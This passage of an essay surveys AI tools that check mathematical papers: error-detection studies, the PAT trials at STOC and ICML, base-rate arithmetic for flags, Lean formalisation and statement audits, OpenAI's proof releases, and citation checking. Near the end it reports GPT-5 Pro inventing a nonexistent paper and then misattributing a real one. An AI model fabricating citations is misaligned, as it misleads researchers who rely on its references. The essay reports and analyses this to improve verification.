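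The search could also miss errors. It covered only main theorems, so false lemmas and invalid proofs of true theorems could go undetected. Some false theorems also have no counterexample that anyone could write down. For example, if a paper wrongly claims that an object with a certain property exists, refuting the claim requires a proof that no such object exists. So 5.95% is not an estimate of how many papers contain serious errors. In Lamport's small sample of algebra papers, 13% had a stated result that was wrong.

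### Why the rate fell

The drop from 5.95% to 1.46% is the study's most striking result, but the second figure comes from just two papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference this large between the two groups would still arise by chance about 3% of the time. The share of papers with counterexamples of any kind fell from 64% to 39%, a drop much too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

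Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have said privately that they now do this before posting a paper, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. More than a quarter of arXiv papers also began to acknowledge AI use in August and September. Gehrunger also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments written by a model.

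The table gives some support to the first explanation. The share of papers with edge cases fell by about a fifth, the share with minor errors by nearly half, and the share with major errors by three quarters. Authors working from a list of objections would produce roughly this pattern, since they would repair a broken theorem but might not fix an exception at *n* = 1. The second explanation fits the method less well. GPT-6.1 Sol was looking for counterexamples to theorems, and a false theorem has counterexamples however fluent its proof is, though a fluent proof could still lead the model to search in the wrong places.

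A third explanation, compatible with the other two, is that authors who write with a model state their theorems more carefully. The two groups may also differ in their mix of subjects. The papers' age probably doesn't explain the difference, at least if the study used the current version of each paper, because the older papers had had more time to attract complaints and corrections and should have looked better. Comparing authors who had run a check with authors who had not, within the same two months, would settle more than comparing papers from different periods.

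### Flags that somebody checked

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, ran a much smaller exercise and personally verified the results. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that an AI model examined a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas and flagged a mistake in five. All five mistakes were real, and some involved counterexamples to stated theorems.

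One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, a 2023 article in *Semigroup Forum* whose last section contains a delicate calculation. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of certain transformations, but the theorem still seems to hold with the right description. The co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. The fact that two readers found it separately is good evidence that the objection was sound.

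Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but is weak evidence of high precision. A checker whose flags are right only 60% of the time would get the same result about once in thirteen attempts. Castillo-Ramirez also chose papers in areas where an expert could judge the result quickly, and says that the number of missed mistakes is unknown.

*To Err Is Human* reports a firmer precision figure for its checker, 83% on machine learning papers. The checker used a second run of GPT-5 to remove false positives from the first. Measuring its precision required experts to judge the objections one by one.

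### Flags that nobody checked

Igor Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, worked on a far larger scale. His 2025 paper *From Euler to Today* describes a system, built with the help of GPT-5 and Claude, that writes full referee's reports covering correctness, novelty, significance and a suitable level of journal. The system compares each paper's proofs with proofs the model produces, then gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

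Rivin's abstract on arXiv gives results for just over 37,000 papers. The system found errors in 2,271 of 23,761 papers in numerical analysis (9.6%), in 862 of 13,209 in geometric topology (6.5%), and in none of 93 in category theory, a very abstract field that studies structures through the maps between them. The full text has different figures. Geometric topology drops to 16 errors in 446 papers (3.6%), while category theory rises to 228 in 3,720 (6.1%). The full text also adds dynamical systems, which has the highest error rate among the larger samples (11.4% of 20,666 papers). The samples in the full text add up to about 49,000 papers, but the conclusion refers to more than 65,000. The discussion still offers possible reasons in places for why category theory has no errors.

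These inconsistencies would matter less if people had checked the flags. Rivin describes no systematic human check and gives no precision figure, so the error rates only measure how often the model flagged something. A field can score badly because its papers contain more mistakes or because the model handles that field less well. In category theory, the model got 8.5% of the theorems wrong by the system's own assessment. That figure counts theorems and the 6.1% counts papers, so we cannot compare them directly, but it shows that the model made mistakes on a similar scale.

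Rivin describes only the historical cases in any detail. The system reported errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and its verdict on four of them was "both wrong". In one of those four, the counterexample to Euler's claim about infinite sums of powers of *x* uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. Rivin's text describes the gaps between these exponents as unbounded, but they alternate between 1 and 2. Euler's claim may still be false, but a careful reader would have caught the mistake about the gaps. arXiv also holds these papers in modern translation, so the translators may have introduced some of the errors.

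The system's verdict on Dirichlet's theorem about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions was "both wrong" on key aspects, though nobody doubts the theorem. It also marked the exposition incomplete, partly for stating some standard relations without proof, which a referee would normally allow. If the system applied the same standard to modern papers, it would have flagged much that specialists consider finished.

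Rivin also published the system's journal recommendations for 13,198 papers in geometric topology. It recommended 56 (0.4%) for the top general journals, 2,041 (15.5%) for the leading journals in the field, 2,572 (19.5%) for strong field journals, and 7,444 (56.4%) for specialist journals. It classed the other 1,085 (8.2%) as notes and other short pieces. Rivin says that the distribution agrees with how mathematicians see the field, but does not run the obvious test of comparing the recommendations with the journals that published the papers. The top group included Lisa Piccirillo's proof that the Conway knot is not slice and Ian Agol's proof of the virtual Haken conjecture. Both were famous long before the system existed, so a model could rank them highly from their reputation alone.

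A newer project has a firmer basis for its flags but leaves the same question open. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of research papers that AI models, including Gemini 4, rewrote in the language of the proof assistant Lean. An outside survey counted 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). When the model could not prove a theorem, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. The records for 1,109 papers, about 4%, list a refuted key result, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

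One of the flagged papers concerns Bayesian learning, a way of updating estimates as data arrive. Several of its theorems assume that a loss function, which measures how bad an estimate is, reaches a lowest value. The model gave a function that keeps falling towards 0 but never reaches it. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected statements, so according to the project's own notes, the flaw is real but repairable. In other cases the model may have refuted something the author never claimed, because it translated the theorem wrongly or missed an unstated convention. DeepMind warns against treating the discrepancies as errors in the papers. According to the records, the reviewers are AI agents and nobody has contacted the authors.

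The headline rates are therefore hard to compare. Formal Papers reports 4%, MathArena reports 6% for major errors and 64% for all counterexamples, and Rivin reports up to 13.6% for a small group of historical and general papers. The rates differ partly because the papers checked were different, but probably more because the studies differ in how serious a fault must be to count.

### Two conferences offer a checker to authors

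Google's PAT had its first large trials with authors, who are well placed to judge objections to their papers because they know what they meant. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered it in November 2025, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, followed in January 2026. Both trials used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is now well out of date.

STOC's *Experimental Program* kept the tool separate from refereeing. Authors who opted in uploaded a full draft by 1 November and could expect an emailed report within about 48 hours, in time to revise before the final deadline. The programme committee, which decides what to accept, never saw the reports. The organisers promised not to store the papers or train models on them. They also warned that the tool did not account for folklore, the results that specialists take for granted and seldom write down,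 and might flag a proof that relied on them. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff told authors they would be supplying data for judging the tool's use at later conferences.

At ICML the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers in under two weeks, taking around half an hour for each. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory learned of a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC the figure was 11.6%, or about 14 authors. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers may be less rigorous because ICML is not a theory conference. They consider the STOC figure high too, because STOC reviewers rarely check proofs completely and would probably have missed these errors.

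Some of the errors were serious. One author wrote that an "embarrassingly simple bug" had escaped the whole team for months, and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, credited the tool with finding a fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. These reports are the best evidence from the trials because the people who confirmed the errors understood the proofs better than anyone and had no reason to invent embarrassing mistakes.

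Jayaram and colleagues report that 97% of the 124 STOC authors and 92.1% of the 733 ICML authors who responded to their surveys said they would use the tool again. But only 55.8% of respondents at STOC and 64.8% at ICML found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

An error checker can be useful to authors even when many of its objections are wrong. An author can dismiss a false objection in a minute or two, and catching one real error before the deadline is worth an hour of reading mistaken objections. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors filtered out the unhelpful feedback and kept the useful parts. An editor who has never worked on the problem can't sort the feedback nearly as quickly.

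Authors can also be satisfied with the tool without knowing what it missed. Suppose a proof contains two fatal errors and PAT finds one. The author fixes that error, submits a paper that is still wrong, and rates the tool highly. An author whose only error went unnoticed may be just as pleased. One reader of Woodruff's invitation asked whether anyone had tried the tool on the bogus proofs that experts regularly receive about P and NP, the most famous problem in the field. Such a test would at least have given a detection rate for one kind of bad paper.

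The surveys also have ordinary weaknesses. ICML received 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, so at least four fifths of the papers had no response, and the published STOC results include only people who agreed to publication. The ICML organisers give conflicting figures for the share of respondents who found the feedback very or mostly helpful, 73.3% in the retrospective and 90.7% in the later paper. There was also no comparison group of authors who got no report, so we can't tell how many of the bugs authors would have found in a last reading of their own.

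### What a flag or a clean report is worth

Editors need to know how likely a paper is to be wrong when the checker flags it, and how likely it is to be wrong when the report is clean. None of these exercises measured either probability directly. Both depend on the base rate, which is how common errors are before any checking.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and 60 contain a major error, close to the rate MathArena reported for its older group. Suppose also that a checker flags 60% of the faulty papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These two flagging rates are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

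- Of the 60 faulty papers, the checker flags 36 and passes 24.
- Of the 940 sound papers, it flags 94 and passes 846.

The editor sees 130 flags, of which 36 are right, so a flagged paper has a 28% chance of containing a major error. Among the 870 papers that pass, 24 are faulty, or 2.8%. In general, if π is the share of faulty papers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the two chances are

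P(faulty | flag) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

P(faulty | clean) = π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its first row is the case above.

| Faulty papers per 1,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged paper is faulty | Faulty papers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 10% | 36 | 94 | 28% | 24 of 870 (2.8%) |
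| 60 | 90% | 10% | 54 | 94 | 36% | 6 of 852 (0.7%) |
| 60 | 60% | 5% | 36 | 47 | 43% | 24 of 917 (2.6%) |
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% | 8 of 890 (0.9%) |
| 200 | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 of 800 (10%) |

If the checker detected a much larger share of errors, a clean report would be far more reassuring, but flags would be only a little more reliable because false ones would still outnumber true ones. Halving the false alarm rate would make flags much more reliable, with little effect on how reassuring a clean report is.

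It would not be fair to reject a paper because of a flag alone in any of these cases. In the first row, an editor who did so would turn away 94 sound papers to stop 36 bad ones. But a flag raises the chance of a major error from 6% to 28%, which is a good reason to look at the flagged passage. The 10% false alarm rate assumes that the editor hears only about alleged major errors. If every edge case counted as a flag, a checker like MathArena's would flag more than half of all papers, and the editor would soon stop reading the reports.

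The time needed to check a flag depends on the kind of objection. A claim that Lemma 3.2 fails for *n* = 2, with the calculation attached, takes a few minutes to confirm or dismiss, as Castillo-Ramirez points out, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. At ten minutes each, the 130 flags take about 22 hours, or 36 minutes for each real error. A vaguer complaint, such as that a step on page 20 lacks justification, can easily take an afternoon. At four hours each, the same flags take 520 hours, or more than 14 for each real error. That is still far less than the 8,000 to 10,000 hours that referees would spend on 1,000 papers at the usual rate. An editor can reduce the checking time by requiring each serious flag to include a counterexample, or at least to identify the exact step and the hypothesis that fails, though some genuine errors will not fit that form.

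A clean report is easier to misuse because no one has to act on it. In the first row, it lowers the chance of a major error from 6% to 2.8%. That is useful, but it doesn't justify skipping the referee, since 24 of the 60 faulty papers also passed and nothing distinguishes them from the sound ones.

The report is even less useful if the author has already used the same checker. Suppose all 1,000 authors run it before submitting and properly fix the 36 errors it finds. The journal then receives 24 faulty papers, all with errors that the checker missed. If it misses them again, every flag the journal sees is false, and a clean report is no reassurance. In practice, a second run would catch a few of the 24. Some authors may rewrite passages until the checker stops flagging them, whether or not the mathematics has improved. The fall in MathArena's figures suggests that many authors already run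 a checker on their drafts, so an editor would learn more from a different checker or from a referee who reads the proof.

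## Checking a proof with a proof assistant

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether it has checked the theorem the paper claims. The formal statement may not mean the same thing as the paper's, or the formal proof may assume something that the paper claims to prove. When a language model finds no fault, there is also still substantial doubt about whether the proof's reasoning is correct.

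### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Suppose someone wants to check that the sum of two even integers is even. They define an even integer as one that equals *k* + *k* for some integer *k*, and then state the theorem:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = a + a) (hn : ∃ b, n = b + b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = c + c
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers and ∃ for "there is". The second line assumes that *m* and *n* are even, and the third gives the conclusion. The proof takes the numbers *a* and *b* from the assumptions, sets *c* equal to *a* + *b*, and uses the laws of addition to show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).

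Lean stores a proof as data called a term, and treats the statement being proved as the term's type. A small program called the kernel applies a fixed set of rules to check whether the term has that type. People and AI models rarely write these terms in full. Instead, they write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to finish a calculation by algebra, and Lean expands them into a complete term for the kernel to check. Faulty tactics and errors by AI models can waste a lot of time, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid term that results.

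The kernel also requires a proof of a lemma's hypotheses every time the lemma is used. This would expose the earlier structural error, in which an author applied a lemma about closed intervals to an open one, because nobody could prove that the interval is closed. The check works the same way however many pages separate the lemma from its use.

### When the formal statement means something else

Lean accepts the following line, which states that some real number *x* has 1/*x* = 0:

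```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics this is false, because no real number has 0 as its reciprocal and 1/0 has no value. But a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines anything divided by zero as 0. The proof uses 0 as *x* and cites the library's theorem about division by zero.

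This doesn't make Lean inconsistent. In the library, the rule that *x* · (1/*x*) = 1 requires *x* ≠ 0, so nobody can use it to derive 0 = 1. The statement is true in Lean because the division sign means something slightly different there. To express what a mathematician would mean, the author has to add the condition *x* ≠ 0, and Lean can then prove that no such *x* exists.

Conventions like this can also make the word-for-word translation of a true theorem false. Mathlib gives a function the derivative 0 wherever it has no derivative. In ordinary mathematics, a function on the real line whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant. The word-for-word translation of this theorem is false because a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point has derivative 0 in Lean even at the jump. The translation must add that the function is differentiable.

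A reader therefore has to check statement fidelity, meaning that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper. The Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a public record of Lean users' conversations, includes a more serious case from January 2026. Someone had claimed a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, using a public formal statement of it. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, in part because a quantity *T* in it was a real number. If *T* is how long the solution lasts, as the name suggests, the difficulty is that every real number is finite, while the prize problem is about solutions for all time. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time.

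### What acceptance guarantees

Schiller (2026) explains what kernel checking guarantees in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, an audit of a very large Lean proof. If a sound kernel accepts a proof of a statement with no hypotheses, that statement follows in Lean's logic from the axioms the proof uses. It doesn't matter how strange the intermediate steps look or who wrote them.

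The axioms therefore need checking. Mathlib rests on three standard ones, but an author can declare more, and a theorem proved from an extra axiom is only as reliable as that axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two other shortcuts. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts everything built on it. The tactic `native_decide` uses Lean's compiler for part of the work, and the compiler is much more code to trust than the kernel. The command `#print axioms` shows which axioms a theorem depends on and also reveals both shortcuts.

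Checking which axioms a theorem depends on doesn't expose its hypotheses, which are part of the statement. A theorem of the form "if *H*, then *T*" can depend on only the three standard axioms even if *H* is unproved. This is a legitimate way to formalise a paper that relies on results nobody has yet put into Lean, and *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) takes results from the geometry literature as hypotheses in this way. But if one of these results is false as formalised, the hypotheses can never all hold, and the theorem is vacuously true whatever its conclusion. This was a real risk, because the project came across two faulty inputs. One was a false statement in the literature that the formalisation reproduced correctly, and the other did not match its source.

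Having to state a hypothesis can also show an author where a proof is incomplete. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a manuscript arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer advised the author to formalise it. Lean accepted large parts, but it did not accept the last step until the author stated, as a separate hypothesis, a claim that the manuscript had passed over. The result is now a correct conditional theorem, which is weaker than the manuscript's original claim.

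Lean checks only the formal proof. If that proof takes a different route from the paper, lemmas that appear only in the paper remain unchecked. For instance, the Lebrun–Salamon formalisation does not prove one of the paper's bounds in all dimensions, because the formal proof doesn't need that generality. A mathematician who later cites the general bound must rely on the printed argument alone.

The kernel could have a bug, though for most papers this is the least of these worries. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its authors. They disagree on how likely it is that a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw. Comparator is a program that independently checks Lean proofs against a given statement. Either a subtly wrong statement or a vulnerability in Lean would count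 as a flaw. Checking the proof with a second, separately written kernel protects well against the vulnerability but not against the wrong statement.

### How formalisation became cheap

Formalisation used to be far too slow for refereeing. Hales's team took about eleven years to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, finishing in 2014. Autoformalisation, in which a model translates the proof, has quickly changed this.

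An early success was the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error. In January 2024 Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich launched a project to formalise it. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had completed the formalisation in about three weeks. Gauss still needed a good deal of human help. A participant in a discussion that month (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) explains that when Gauss failed to prove a statement, it reported that the formal version was wrong, the step was too big, or sometimes the original claim was incorrect. A mathematician then added intermediate statements to break up the big steps. Early in 2026 Gauss also completed formal proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, again within weeks.

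The next advance was the formalisation of a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had found the counterexample, and the argument uses class field theory, a part of number theory with no short proofs. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz recalls that in 2025 formalising the global part of that theory "seemed like a fantasy". On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation, with no assumptions beyond the axioms.

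By the summer a single author could do something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol formalised nearly all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) in eight days of round-the-clock work, after the paper's author requested this on 31 July. On the second day it found gaps in two of the arguments, which several independent AI reviews had missed, and it then repaired both the arguments and the formal proofs. The reviews and the formalisation came from the same kind of system, so the difference probably lies in the method. A model reading a proof can accept a step because it looks plausible, but a model formalising it has to supply a proof of the step that the kernel accepts.

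Formalisation was finding faults in written proofs before language models were used to formalise them. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, describes formalising the main results of a number theory paper without help from language models. This uncovered many errors and omissions in the written proof, all of which the final version addresses.

The cost of a formal proof still varies enormously. One reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), an outsider to the project, estimates that the computing for OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations cost $1 million or $2 million. This suggests that some results still cost far more than a week of a subscription. An ordinary paper in a field that Mathlib covers well will be much cheaper to formalize than one whose basic objects nobody has defined in Lean.

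### OpenAI's October 2026 release

The largest test so far of how formal proofs fit into publication began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased internal model produced them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more as it obtained them.

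According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and included 372 in the release. It claims to have fully solved 63% of those and to have solved another 27% in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372, or about 156. The other 216 or so have only written arguments, and the release's notes warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

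On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three concerned Weil classes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes included repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation. A spokesperson said that OpenAI corrects errors where it can and withdraws a paper when it cannot.

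金融界's account of the announcement does not mention Lean, but the three withdrawn manuscripts very probably had no complete Lean proof of their main results. An argument that fails because of a wrong sign would not have passed Lean's kernel. If Lean had accepted the theorem by some other argument, OpenAI could have kept the theorem and rewritten the text instead of withdrawing the paper. At most, the two dependent papers could have had conditional proofs that took the faulty construction as a hypothesis. The 14 revised papers may have had complete Lean proofs, because a paper can state its theorem carelessly or leave out an assumption even when the Lean file has both right.

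Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but this counts only the faults that somebody found and OpenAI acted on within about three days, so it is a poor guide to how many remain. The withdrawals also show how a fault in one paper can affect others that rely on it. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, as Leech and colleagues note.

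The formalised results have a different weakness. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. How much this matters depends on the statement. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a number theorist who reads Lean can check it quickly. Statements about objects that Mathlib lacks are harder to check, as an earlier OpenAI result had shown.

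### Two objections to the August results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company's model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. The company took responsibility for their correctness. Two objections attracted attention, one to a Lean proof and one to a printed proof, but neither has held up.

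The first objection concerned Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups often give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this cannot happen for groups that are ICC and have a strong property called Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's disproof gives an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

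Within a day, a critic claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups were not ICC. If so, the result would not bear on the conjecture, which covers only ICC groups. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) follows the dispute through August. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent mistake in its group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text appeared to be machine-generated.

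The formal statement comes closer than any of that to settling the mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi found that it lists the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted the theorem with that condition included, so the groups must satisfy it unless Lean's check was faulty.

Kallel and El Louadi are more cautious. They say the dispute is about whether lemmas proved for one class of groups apply to the groups actually constructed, and that reading the statement cannot resolve this kind of mismatch. This would be a reasonable worry about a printed proof, but Lean's kernel checks this, because a lemma about one class of groups can't be applied to a group without a proof that the group belongs to the class.

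Kallel and El Louadi make a stronger case about definitions. The Connes statement is 223 lines long and introduces 22 definitions of its own, including property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. A mistake in any of these could change the theorem, and the kernel would not detect it. Lean sorts its objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes, and the definition of property (T) oddly considers only representations in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters. It should be harmless for the groups in question because they are countable. The part of any representation generated by a single vector is therefore small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe, and property (T) depends only on such parts.

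Later work has made it more certain that the conjecture is false. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the mathematician Zhou separately constructed two different groups in the class with the same algebra. One such pair is enough to refute the conjecture. Zhou's paper discloses help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's result, meaning that some of it still rests on hypotheses. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now records the conjecture as disproved. The objection to OpenAI's proof has not held up, although Zhou's pair does not independently confirm the stronger claim of an infinite family.

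The other objection was about a reversed condition in the printed proof of a theorem in quantum information. The theorem concerns games in which two players who share a quantum state try to win many rounds at once. In an early audit, a condition in one lemma appeared to require a high probability of winning further rounds, but the argument needed a high probability of losing them. A counterexample to the condition seemed possible.

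The printed condition was actually correct:

(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) Σ_{*i* ∉ *D*} P(W̅ᵢ | W_*D*) > δ

Here *n* is the number of rounds, *D* is a set of rounds already considered, W_*D* is the event that the players win all of those, and the bar over Wᵢ means that they lose round *i*. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and they say any account that still lists it as an error is out of date.

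A program that referees papers from extracted text can make the same mistake on any formula with a bar, a prime or a small subscript. An editor can prevent much of this by giving the program the author's source file. The mistake could not have affected Lean's copy of the theorem, because Lean code has no typesetting to lose. But if the printed condition really had been reversed, the Lean proof would not have revealed the error, and readers would have had a correct theorem with a faulty explanation of why it holds.

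A milder version of that problem affects one of the ten results, Ehrhart's conjecture, which bounds the volume of certain convex bodies. Two assessments of the printed proof found no error, but one called for major revision because the analysis was too compressed to check independently. Lean had already accepted the theorem. Across 18 assessments of the ten results, Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed serious error in a main result, though they stress that the assessments vary in depth.

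### How a person audits a formal statement

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little of a formal proof an auditor may need to read. On 20 November 2026, L. Alpöge released 175,187 machine-written Lean files without an accompanying paper, too many for anyone to read in a reasonable time. Schiller began by compiling the files from source with the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib specified in the release. This took 52 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores and produced no errors.

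Schiller then had Lean print the final theorem's statement and its axioms. The axioms were the three standard ones. The statement was Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis`, which says that if *s* is a complex number with ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The usual wording doesn't mention 1, but Mathlib's version excludes it because the zeta function has no value there and Lean has to assign it an arbitrary one. Schiller also wrote the statement out in full under a new name and derived it from the released theorem, to make sure that `RiemannHypothesis` meant what it should. A search of the source files for `sorry`, added axioms and other known ways around the kernel found none.

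A critic named Nielsen had instead read down into the archive's proof. Nielsen found that a condition meant to express some geometry was defined simply as "true", and concluded that the whole proof was an empty tautology. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. Suppose a certificate has two parts, "true" and "5 = 2 + 3". The first part is worthless, but the second can still be used to prove that 5 = 2 + 3. Schiller also traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends, and found no step that uses information from the trivial condition. The trace was not strictly necessary, because an empty step inside an accepted proof cannot make its conclusion false. An empty definition in the theorem's statement could make the theorem worthless, so auditors should look for empty definitions there.

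Most theorems are harder to audit than this one because their statements are not already in Mathlib. For the ten August results, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduced 218 new definitions, and the auditor has to trace each one back to Mathlib and compare it with what specialists mean by the term. For example, the statement about the closest vector problem, a question in computational complexity, uses its own definitions of Turing machines and the class NP.

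The order of words such as "every" and "some" needs care. Even Hales's project had a slip of this kind, which Kallel and El Louadi report from a 2017 note by Scharf. The density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* should be at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, with one constant *c* that works for every packing. The version Hales established lets *c* depend on the packing. The usual form of the Kepler conjecture still follows, because for any single packing *c*/*r* goes to zero as *r* grows. In another theorem, the same slip could replace a hard claim with an easy one.

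Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can certify that a formal statement matches an informal idea, because the program would need a formal version of the idea, and someone would have to check that version too. That seems right, but Lean can still greatly reduce what a person has to check. If an author has written their own definition of something already in Mathlib, the auditor can ask for a Lean proof that the two agree, and then only has to trust a definition that many other people have read and used. For a new definition, the auditor can ask for proofs that it holds for a textbook example and fails for a textbook non-example. This would expose a definition of ICC that accepted a finite group, for instance. For a theorem with hypotheses, an example that satisfies all of them at once shows that the theorem is not vacuous.

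Lean users already expect some of these checks from anyone who claims to have solved an open problem. In a December discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute describes a proposal to put each famous problem in its own file, so that anyone could paste in a claimed solution and see whether it compiles, changes the statement or assumes extra axioms. A journal could ask for the same kind of file, with the statement fixed before the proof arrives. Someone would still have to compare the formal statement with the theorem printed in the paper. For the Connes result, Kallel and El Louadi think the right person could read the 223 lines in an afternoon, but vouching for the definitions would take days and require a specialist in von Neumann algebras who is also fluent in Lean.

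## Checking citations and whether the result is new

A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true but not that it is new, which matters a great deal to the editors whom Geist and colleagues surveyed. A referee has to ask four different questions about how a paper relates to earlier work:

- Does each cited work exist?
- Does it say what the paper claims it says?
- Do the references leave out relevant earlier work?
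- Is the main result already known?

A language model that answers from memory can describe an invented paper as fluently as a real one, so a useful checker has to search. In this process, called retrieval, the checker queries databases and the web, opens the documents it finds, and gives their text to the model along with the submission.

### Checking the references a paper gives

Checking whether a cited work exists is mostly mechanical. The checker splits the reference into authors, title, journal and year, and looks for a matching record in an index such as MathSciNet, the online version of *Mathematical Reviews*. A missing record doesn't prove that the author or a model invented the work, because indexes cover theses and unpublished manuscripts poorly.

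Invented references are often close to real ones. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 Pro for the details of one step in a proof. The model cited a paper that does not exist, by an author who had written on closely related topics. When Gowers complained, it cited a real paper under the wrong authors' names, and that paper seemed to contain exactly the result he wanted. A checker that deleted unmatched references would have discarded a useful lead, so it should also look for the nearest real paper.

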